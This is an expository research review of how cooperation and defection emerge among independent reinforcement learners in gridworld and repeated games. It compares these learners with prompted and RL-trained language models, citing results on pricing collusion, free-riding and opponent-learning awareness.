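A gridworld has no payoff table, so researchers estimate one. They choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, and train agents in conditions that produce very low or very high values. They classify agents below a lower threshold as cooperators and those above an upper threshold as defectors. They then have cooperators and defectors play full episodes in every combination, and use the average total rewards as estimates of R, S, T and P.

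These estimates depend on which agents the researchers trained. Policies between the two thresholds belong to neither group. A defector that trained against cooperators might earn a higher T than one that learned to attack in a different version of the game. So even if the matrix shows a dilemma between the two groups of policies, it doesn't establish that either group is at an equilibrium of the full game.

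### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent deep Q-networks in two gridworlds. In Gathering, each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears after a fixed delay. Agents can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set number of steps. Hits give no reward, so an agent gains from them only by having the apples to itself while the rival is gone.

After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples reappeared slowly and when a rival stayed away longer after being hit. Most of the dilemmas in the estimated payoff matrices were prisoner's dilemmas, in which greed and fear both favor aggression. The greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. The fear arises because two aggressive agents remove each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an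 aggressive rival gets no time alone with them.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, each wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the group bonus was larger and when the reward covered a wider area. They learned either to meet first and then chase the prey together, or to find the prey and wait for the other wolf. The payoff matrices included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and hawk-dove games.

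Leibo and colleagues also varied the learners themselves, with these effects on defection:

| Change to the learners | Attacks in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger replay buffer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Larger network | More | Fewer |

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because different behaviours are hard to learn in each. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to aim to attack. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without watching its partner, but hunting together takes coordination. A larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn, whether or not it is cooperative. This explanation is plausible, although the comparison covers only two network sizes. A payoff matrix would not show this difference, since both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma.

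A higher discount factor, which makes agents more patient, encourages attacks in Gathering but supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Attacking in Gathering takes time now and brings extra apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to do it. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because one agent could not collect them all.

A larger replay buffer reduced defection even though it holds more outdated experience of the partner. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience improves agents' dodging more than their aim in Gathering, and gives wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

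### Partners from other runs

Since wolves can cooperate in more than one way, a policy that works with one partner may fail with another. Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this problem with a *joint-policy correlation* test. They trained several pairs of independent learners in the same game, changing only the random seed, and then had every first player play 100 episodes with every second player. The loss is the percentage drop in the two players' total reward when they play with partners from a different run instead of their original partners.

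| Game | Original partners | Partners from other runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Gathering without the beam | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% |
| Reaching two destinations | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% |

The paper reports a loss of 62.5% for the middle map, slightly more than its averages imply. In laser tag, an agent earns a point for hitting the other twice, and the agent that is hit loses no points, so the totals count hits by either player. The loss grew with the size of the map, as agents saw less of it at a time. The loss was close to zero in the last two games, presumably because each agent could do well without adjusting to the other.

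The learners in this test used Reactor, a method that keeps a separate policy alongside its value estimates, but Lanctot and colleagues noticed similar effects with deep Q-networks. The pricing algorithms in the previous section failed in the same way when they met sellers from other runs. A researcher who tests independent learners only with their training partners can therefore greatly overestimate what they have learned.

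Agents can avoid much of this loss by training against a mixture of partners. Lanctot and colleagues trained policies in levels, starting from random play, with each level learning to respond to a mix of the policies below it. With ten levels, the loss in laser tag fell to between 5.5% and 15%. Five levels did almost as well on the largest map, but with three the loss was still about 25%. In the game with two destinations, however, even the original partners earned less with this method, 90.2 instead of 108.7.

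### Harvest and Clean Up

Many later studies use two games for larger groups, Harvest and Clean Up. In Harvest, agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In the *SocialJax* version (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an apple takes 40 steps on average to grow back if at least three other apples are within two tiles, 200 if there are two, and 1,000 if there is only one. If there are none, it never grows back. In Clean Up, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Agents earn rewards from apples but not from cleaning, so each would prefer the others to clean.

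Guo and colleagues trained seven independent learners in each game and varied a weight that sets how much each agent's training reward depends on what the others earn. At a weight of 0, an agent receives only its own reward, and at a weight of 1, all agents receive the same reward. At a weight of 0.5, an agent keeps 25% of its own reward and receives 12.5% of each of the other six agents' rewards. The table gives the average returns.

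| Weight on each other agent's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

When each agent was rewarded only for its own results, the agents ate the apples in the open field until about one was left on the map, compared with 24 under a common reward. In Clean Up, they cleaned about nine river tiles, compared with 110 under a common reward, and earned nothing.

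To see why selfish learners fail, Guo and colleagues mixed agents from the common-reward runs with agents from the selfish runs. In the open field, a single selfish agent did severe damage because it took the last apple in each patch. But when all the others cooperated, an agent did better by cooperating too. Harvest therefore resembles a stag hunt, in which restraint benefits an agent only if the others are also restrained, and independent learners begin among unrestrained agents.

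Clean Up mainly involves greed. Apples grow only after at least three agents clean, but once enough do, another agent earns more by only eating. A common reward removes this temptation, but it makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions helped. An agent can also still do nothing and benefit from the others' work. Guo and colleagues suggest that these problems are why Clean Up went better when agents kept some extra stake in their own rewards. But the intermediate results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ranking of the weights is uncertain.

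These learners used PPO, not Q-learning, so Q-learners with the same rewards might score differently. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still uses deep Q-networks as independent learners in Harvest, giving each agent its own replay buffer of 20,000 steps. Switching to language models does not remove the problem. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested teams in a version of Harvest with hidden rules, and every team eventually used up the apples.

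Selfish learners in Harvest sometimes recover after exhausting the apples. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes three phases seen in earlier work: agents explore and harvest inefficiently, then exhaust the apples, and finally harvest more sustainably. But these agents may not have learned restraint. In many versions, agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery in earlier experiments to this beam, since fewer active agents eat fewer apples. Researchers can't distinguish restraint from the removal of rivals by total reward alone, so they also measure how evenly the reward is shared, how late in the episode agents still find apples, and how much of the time agents are in play.

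### Patience and a worsening environment

Harvest and Clean Up are too complex to analyse exactly, but smaller games can share their main feature, that defecting now makes the environment worse later. The paper by Geng and colleagues that derived an exploration limit for memoryless learners also analysed a two-player game with a productive state and a degraded state. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b₁ in the productive state or by a smaller amount, b₂, in the degraded one. The next round is in the productive state if both players cooperate and in the degraded state otherwise.

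If both players otherwise always cooperate, one defection saves a player c now and costs it b₁ − b₂ in the next round. Cooperation is therefore stable if

γ > c/(b₁ − b₂)

With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, a policy of cooperating in both states can be stable only if the discount factor is above one-third. It can be stable even though the learners see only the state of the environment, not their partner's last move, because the environment penalizes defection. In the ordinary repeated game, the partner would have to do that.

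The penalty is weaker in a large group. In a version of the public goods game with k members, the shared pool grows by a factor r₁ in the productive state or r₂ in the degraded one. If one member of a productive group defects, the environment degrades with probability 1/k. Provided that γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1, cooperation in both states is stable if

k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂)

With factors of 2.8 and 1.2 and very patient learners, the limit on group size is about 4.4, so groups of up to four can sustain cooperation. In simulations with 105 Q-learners, cooperation became less common as groups grew.

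In populations where agents have reputations, patience may help only up to a point. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation appeared only when Q-learners had a low learning rate and a high discount factor. But in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), cooperation was strongest at an intermediate discount factor. According to the latter paper, clusters of cooperators grow because a good reputation helps the agents at their edges, and agents that give too much weight to the distant future undervalue this immediate advantage.

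### Exploration as a way out of defection

Even when cooperation is stable, learners that start by defecting may never reach it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. In their game, players in a prosperous state face a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Any defection moves them to a degraded state, where both earn nothing and have a 5% chance of leaving each round.

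At a discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating with a cooperative partner is worth 40, while defecting once and then cooperating is worth only about 16. But if the partner always defects, the environment degrades whatever the player does, so cooperating just leaves the player 1 worse off. Cooperation and defection can therefore both be stable.

The players were actor-critic learners that received a bonus for keeping their choices random. Only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation with a small bonus, but all of them did with a moderate one. The bonus weakened strong preferences for defection, and the players spent more time in the prosperous state, which made cooperation more valuable. A larger bonus could undermine cooperation because it also weakened the preference for cooperating.

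The result may not carry over to a gridworld. Agents that choose randomly between C and D sometimes both cooperate, but agents that move randomly in Wolfpack rarely end up hunting together. The researchers warn that more randomness in individual movements can disrupt coordinated sequences of actions. Their game also has only two players, whose actions in the degraded state have no effect.

Random variation can also come from the data a learner uses for each update. In the public goods game above, Q-learners escaped defection sooner in networks where each learner belonged to fewer groups. These learners collected fewer samples between updates, so their estimates varied more by chance. Small samples had a similar effect on pairs of memory-one learners, although here the researchers inferred the cause of the earlier escape from its timing.

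### How many neighbours help

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and varied the number of neighbours each one played from 1 to 12. Each learner chose one action for all its neighbours and received the average payoff. Its state was the number of neighbours that cooperated. The temptation to defect was weak, with payoffs of 1.1 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.1 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperation peaked at three neighbours. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, it peaked among learners with four neighbours, while the hubs almost always defected. At a discount factor of 0.7 or below, cooperation on the grid was negligible for any number of neighbours.

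Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information and having too much to learn. With one neighbour, learners defected persistently and cooperated only when exploring. With three, they typically alternated between about 6 rounds of cooperation and about 15 of defection. With twelve, they cooperated for only one round at a time and switched often, which the researchers took as a sign that the learners had not formed a clear policy. A higher learning rate raised cooperation in large neighbourhoods and lowered it in small ones, as one would expect if learners with many neighbours had too little experience of each state.

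A likely difficulty is that states with many cooperating neighbours hardly ever occurred, so learners seldom found out what cooperation was worth in them. The size of the Q-table is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since even a learner with twelve neighbours had only 26 Q-values and played two million rounds.

The number of neighbours also changes the game. A learner with twelve neighbours has little influence on what any one of them sees, so it gains less by encouraging them to cooperate, much as a member of a large group has little influence on the environment in Geng and colleagues' model. Each learner on the grid also appears to have drawn its neighbours separately. If so, a learner with one neighbour would have only a one-in-four chance of being observed by that neighbour, and its cooperation would often go unreturned. To separate these effects from the effect of information, an experiment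 would have to keep each learner's partners the same and change only how many of them it can observe.

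## How do prompted language models differ in the same games?

Researchers have also put prompted agents into repeated dilemmas, pricing markets, coordination games and gridworlds. A prompted agent often behaves very differently from a Q-learner in the same game, but the two differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to identify.

| | Independent Q-learner | Prompted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the game | Its state, its actions and the rewards it receives | Usually the rules, in words |
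| Starting point | Arbitrary Q-values | Training text that includes accounts of dilemmas and cartels |
| How it adapts | Each reward changes a Q-value | New results enter the prompt, and the weights stay the same |
| Goal | Discounted reward, built into the update | Whatever the prompt states, if anything |
| Exploration | A schedule the experimenter sets | Random sampling of text, plus any trials the model proposes |
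| Record of past play | Often one round | Often 3 to 100 rounds |
| Experience of the game | Thousands to millions of rounds | One to 1,000 rounds |

Researchers can attribute a difference in cooperation to reasoning only if the Q-learner and the prompted language model have the same payoffs, actions, record of past play and objective, and equally familiar partners. The Q-learner must also train long enough to learn the game. Even then, the language model may be repeating an answer from its training text, so the same model should also play without writing out any reasoning.

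Most experiments pair copies of one model. Copies tend to respond alike to the same prompt, so these pairs resemble self-play with a shared Q-table more than they resemble two separate learners.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that sellers run by prompted language models can settle on prices above the competitive level. The wording of the prompt affected how high prices went, but they stayed above that level. The result also held when products differed in quality or demand was random.

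Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, paired prompted sellers with Q-learners. They used the market from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

In each period, the prompt gave the seller its unit cost, its discount factor (0.95 for "patient" sellers and 0 for "short-sighted" ones) and the pricing plan it had written the period before. It also listed the seller's prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices for up to 100 past periods, but left out the demand formula. The researchers ran each pairing ten times. Each run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

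| Sellers | Price | Above competitive price | Periods until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted models | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient models of different sizes | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | Did not settle |
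| Patient model and Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Did not settle |

Two sellers that both charge 1.80 have a profit gain of about 91%. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners averaged 85%, but needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach that level. The prompted sellers did not have to learn from rewards alone that a price war is costly, and their written reasoning often mentioned avoiding one.

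Adding sellers had a less simple effect. Three patient models charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Four charged 1.63, and five did not settle on a price but ended at about 1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare all these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but their demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The five sellers therefore ended about 15% above the competitive price, not the 3% that a comparison with 1.47 suggests.

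Price can also be a poor measure of how well sellers cooperate. When the researchers repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price they lose so many customers that their profit gain is only about 14%. A patient seller and a short-sighted one averaged 2.00, which the researchers count as weaker collusion, yet two sellers both charging 2.00 would have a profit gain of about 96%. Two short-sighted sellers charged 1.05, which is barely above cost and well below 1.47, the equilibrium price for sellers that maximize only current profit. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated the discount factor partly as a cue to price high or low.

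### Why did the mixed pairs not settle?

Keppo and colleagues argue that neither kind of seller could interpret the other's pricing. The language model held its price steady to invite cooperation, but the Q-learner, which responds only to rewards, kept switching between prices. In one run with a frozen Q-learner, the model wrote that it was staying at 1.59 to encourage stability. It later cut its price to 1.51 to match its rival. The researchers warn that such written explanations don't reveal the process that produced the price.

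The result could just as well come from pairing the frozen Q-learner with an unfamiliar partner. It had trained with another Q-learner, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learners from separate runs also lose their high prices when they meet. Their re-paired Q-learners averaged about 1.53, or 4% above the competitive price. The language model and the frozen Q-learner ended at 2% above it, so the language model may have lowered prices little more than an unfamiliar Q-learner would have.

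The Q-learner may also have had too little training. Its exploration faded a thousand times faster than in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, so it would have chosen only about 250 prices at random during training. With the 15 prices of the 2020 experiment, its table would have had 3,375 Q-values, and random exploration would have missed most of them. Keppo and colleagues don't report what two of these Q-learners charged when they played each other, so we can't tell whether the language model disrupted high prices that the Q-learner had learned to charge or whether the Q-learner had never learned to charge them.

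A Q-learner that is still learning needs far more than 1,000 periods to build a convention with a new partner. The Q-learner was also still exploring. If its exploration schedule restarted with the new partner, about a quarter of its prices were random, and even the few random prices near the end would have made most pairs fail the 100-period test.

The scoring makes the mixed pairs look more competitive than they were, because the researchers recorded the lower of the two final prices for runs that did not settle, but the average price for runs that did. Still, the pair with a learning Q-learner scored 8%, slightly more than the 7% that the researchers describe as medium collusion between two language models with unequal information. The experiment shows that a prompted seller and a Q-learner don't quickly agree on high prices. To show that this is because the Q-learner can't interpret signals,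 the researchers would also have had to test pairs of well-trained Q-learners, some familiar with each other and some not.

### One round or many

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. In single-round games the five newer models nearly always defected, including two that gave no extended reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed nothing in about 80% of cases.

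Memoryless Q-learners usually defect too, but they have to learn from rewards that defection yields a higher payoff. A language model given the payoff table can work this out before the first move, so it does not go through the cycles of spontaneous coupling.

Cooperation rose when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round and a record of the last three rounds. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation, the average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. The average payoff reached 0.99 in the repeated games but fell to 0.02 in the single-round games.

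Their prisoner's dilemma pays 3, 2, 1 and 0. Apart from scale, it is almost the same as Kasberger and colleagues' game with a reward of 37.5 for mutual cooperation. In the neighbouring games with rewards of 32 and 40, the baseline Q-learners almost never cooperated at a discount factor of 0.75, and cooperated at most 39% of the time at 0.90. The language models did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other dilemmas, so they probably cooperated much more than Q-learners would have. But the language models were given the payoffs, and the prisoner's dilemma is common in training text.

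Changing partners hurt both kinds of agent. When the language models met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record, they averaged 0.32. Extending the record to cover the partner's earlier partners lowered the average to 0.23. Letting players delegate their choice to a mediator (0.70) and letting them agree on payments that depended on their actions (0.80) both worked better than repetition.

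### When reasoning models free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each round, agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. The prompt explained the rules but gave no goal.

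Four non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and almost never gave 5 or fewer. People in a similar experiment averaged 18.3. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of cases. It often wrote in its explanations that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, so the results don't show that more reasoning always reduces cooperation. At the two lower settings it mostly stayed near 10 tokens and rarely free-rode. The figures for o3-mini at the high setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

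The same model can also look cooperative in one study and selfish in another. GPT-4o gave an average of 13.7 of 20 tokens here and never gave 5 or fewer, but it usually gave nothing in the single-round game used in a later study by Tewolde and colleagues. That study told it to maximise its own points, while this one stated no goal, repeated the game and let agents reward or punish one another. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributed.

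### Longer memory

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much history helps by varying how many past rounds agents could see, from 0 to 80. Seven open-weight models played four repeated dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, each against copies of itself. The researchers prompted the agents to seek high long-term rewards and told them there was a 99% chance of another round.

Most models cooperated little with no history. A short history raised cooperation sharply, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds of history and 21% with 80. Some of the declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in the trust game. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. Five of the seven models always or almost always cooperated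 in the prisoner's dilemma once they could see at least one past round.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a long history, such as 80 rounds, keeps old defections in an agent's prompt, where they can keep provoking retaliation. If the agent sees only two rounds, a defection disappears from its prompt after two more, and the agent can return to cooperation much as a win-stay lose-shift player does. To check that the length of the prompt was not the cause, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested.

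Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 7% when it reasoned first. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose the hardest game for each model. The comparison is still unusually good evidence about reasoning, because the model, game and history were the same in both conditions.

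Longer memory affects a Q-learner differently. It adds states to the table, so the learner has less experience of each state. Even so, Kasberger and colleagues' learners cooperated more with two rounds of memory than with one when they explored enough.

The conflicting results on prompted agents make more sense when the conditions are side by side:

| Study | Goal in the prompt | Length of the game | Result |
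|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Own points | One round | Newer models nearly always defect |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Own points | Five rounds on average | Over half the possible gain from cooperation |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | 15 rounds, with rewards and punishments | Ordinary models contribute 69–94%, o1-mini 27% |
| Liu and colleagues | Long-term reward | Up to 500 rounds | From almost none to 100%, depending on model, game and memory |

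An agent that maximises its own points can reasonably defect in a single round and cooperate in a long game. Differences between models in the same long game are harder to explain by incentives. In the public goods game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B always contributed, while GPT-OSS-120B contributed 4% of the time.

### Coordination

Knowing the payoffs should help most in coordination games, where Q-learners often fail because they average over a partner's exploration. But in a *battle of the sexes*, the payoffs don't determine which option to choose. Two players each choose football or ballet. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 and the other gets 7, and if they don't, both get nothing. Taking turns is the obvious fair solution.

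Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested this game in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but here it tended to keep choosing its own preferred option and failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing, a method they call social chain-of-thought. A memory-one Q-learner can also represent an alternating policy because it conditions on the previous round, which a memoryless learner can't do.

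Some newer models still have trouble with simple coordination. In a stag hunt, Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose stag.

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write a program for each of two agents in turn. The model read the other agent's code, wrote a program in response, and revised it using error messages and the rewards from test games. At the end, they kept the pair of programs that had earned the highest total reward.

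In the climbing game, Lin and colleagues' programs reached the best outcome, 11 for each agent, almost immediately. Lin and colleagues did not run a Q-learning baseline, but ordinary Q-learners reached this outcome in only 16% of Matignon and colleagues' runs. Replying well to the partner's current action cannot explain the programs' success by itself, because the best reply to Middle is Middle, which keeps both agents at 7. The model probably picked High from its knowledge of the game. The programs were much less reliable in a foraging gridworld, where two agents had to lift each item together and average rewards fluctuated from one revision to the next.

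*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) did include a Q-learner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for ten agents in Gathering and in a version of Clean Up where cleaning reduces an agent's reward by 1. They revised each program three times after receiving its results. The table shows the ten agents' combined reward per step.

| Method | Gathering | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, first program | 3.71 | 0.45 |
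| Gemini, revised using rewards only | 4.58 | 1.79 |
| Gemini, revised using rewards and social measures | 4.59 | 2.75 |
| Going to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| Q-learner | 0.77 | −0.16 |

About 120 apples reappear every 25 steps in Gathering, so agents can collect at most roughly 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's first program reached more than three-quarters of this before the model had seen any results, which suggests it drew on prior knowledge. Feedback was more important in Clean Up. A low reward there can result from too little cleaning or too much, and the social measures, such as how equally the agents shared the reward, helped the model tell which. Its best programs sent more agents to clean as pollution rose.

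The Q-learner was a weak baseline. All ten agents shared one table, and each was rewarded with half its own reward and half the group average, plus a bonus for cleaning, so they were not strictly independent learners. They trained for 1,000 episodes, or about a million steps, compared with 40 million in Leibo and colleagues' Gathering experiments. Gallego reports no tuning. In Gathering, the Q-learner did worse than a simple rule of going to the nearest apple, even though its state included the direction to that apple. It had evidently not learned to use that information, so the sixfold gap is weak evidence of the limits of Q-learning.

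The programs also had access to the whole map and to ready-made route-finding functions. All ten agents had to run the same program, so none could switch to a selfish one and leave the cleaning to the others. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can design a good plan for a team, not whether self-interested agents would follow it.

When separate agents choose their own moves, knowing the rules is not enough to keep them cooperating. In the *OpenSocialJax* version of Clean Up, Guo and colleagues had teams of five agents work out hidden rules about which tools removed which kinds of waste. The agents made nearly all their discoveries in the first two of five trials. Several models earned less in later trials, and fewer agents cleaned. In a team of different models, one cooperative agent kept the river clean but earned less reward as a result.

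### A proof of convergence

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if they update their beliefs about their partners' strategies by Bayes' rule and their replies to those beliefs become nearly optimal over time.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a similar result in 1993 for players that always choose the exact best reply. Because a language model's output is partly random, Kang instead assumes that an agent samples one possible partner strategy, in proportion to how likely it currently considers each, and plays the best reply to it. As evidence accumulates, the agent predicts its partner's moves more accurately and its replies improve. Once every agent replies almost optimally to accurate predictions, none can gain much by changing its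 policy, which is what an equilibrium requires.

The proof assumes that each agent sees all past actions and that its initial beliefs give some weight to what its partners actually do. For example, an agent that has ruled out grim trigger from the start could never learn that it faces a grim trigger player. The predictions have to become accurate only for situations that arise in play, which avoids earlier impossibility results. The proof also excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. In the main version the agents know the payoffs, but Kang extends the result to agents that learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards.

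The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent believes its partner plays grim trigger with 90% probability and always cooperates with 10%. While both players cooperate, the agent can't tell which strategy its partner is using. One time in ten, it samples "always cooperates" from its beliefs and defects. If the partner is in fact playing grim trigger, the partner then defects forever, and the agent learns to defect too. They end up in an equilibrium that gives both of them lower payoffs than mutual cooperation.

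Agents that look only one move ahead have even less chance of cooperating. Kang shows that if an agent predicts its partner's next move and picks the best immediate reply, play approaches an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Social chain-of-thought, which helped GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes, works this way, so it could undermine cooperation in a dilemma.

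Whether ordinary prompted agents meet the assumptions is uncertain. Kang cites evidence that language models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but it comes from fixed settings, whereas a partner in a repeated game may be adapting. Kang also tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B in five games and reports results consistent with it. But the agent designed to meet the assumptions followed an added procedure for sampling partner strategies and comparing long-run plans, so its success does not show that a model with a plain prompt would do the same.

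## What happens when language models are themselves trained on these games?

Training a language model on a game by reinforcement learning isolates the effect of learning better than comparing a prompted agent with a Q-learner. The model, game and prompt are the same before and after the model trains on its own rewards, so any change in its behaviour comes from that training.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran this test on three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The researchers left out its name and called the actions A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player.

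In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange one message each, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. When the player with the winning hand takes every coin, it earns 100 and the other earns nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. When both ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Within a round, a player always earns more by asking for more, so this game is also a social dilemma.

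### Training on individual rewards

*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, has a model play a group of games from the same starting conditions and scores each move by how much the reward that followed it exceeded the average in the other games. Training then makes high-scoring moves more likely and low-scoring moves less likely. In *multi-agent GRPO*, each player's score depends only on its own rewards, and the method does not account for the partner's learning.

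Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in this way, and all of them ended at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim every item, including those their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then requested all the coins.

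One model played both sides, much as in shared-table self-play. But a language model samples its moves, so its two copies can choose differently, and a copy that defects alone gets a payoff of 5. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two separate agents instead. Each started as a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, saw only the previous round's moves and learned from its own rewards by PPO. The agents ended in mutual defection in all five runs of the prisoner's dilemma and settled on hare in nine of ten runs of a stag hunt.

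### Allowing for the partner's learning

Researchers call an independent learner *naive* because it ignores its partner's learning, even though the partner's next update depends on how the agent plays. If the agent always defects, the partner earns more by defecting and learns to do so. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, it reciprocates cooperation, so the partner can learn to cooperate. An agent that takes this effect into account may find that reciprocating earns more over time than defecting, even if it earns less at first.

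Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a learning rule called LOLA. The agent maximises the reward it would get after the partner has taken one more learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂, where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected long-run rewards, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of their policies, and η is the size of the partner's learning step. A naive learner increases only the first term on the right. The second term is what the agent gains from the partner's learning step, and the agent can increase it because the direction of that step depends on θ₁.

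The experiments used an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. Mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of −1 per round, and mutual defection gave −2. The table shows the agent's average payoff when both players could calculate their learning steps exactly.

| Agent's learning rule | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

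An agent earned more by using LOLA, whether its partner was a naive learner or another LOLA agent. With a naive learner, the LOLA agent took the larger share, but the naive learner also earned more than it would have with another naive learner. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat.

LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them, and assumes the partner learns naively. It must also compute how one player's parameters affect the other's learning step. Piche and colleagues note that the complexity of this computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

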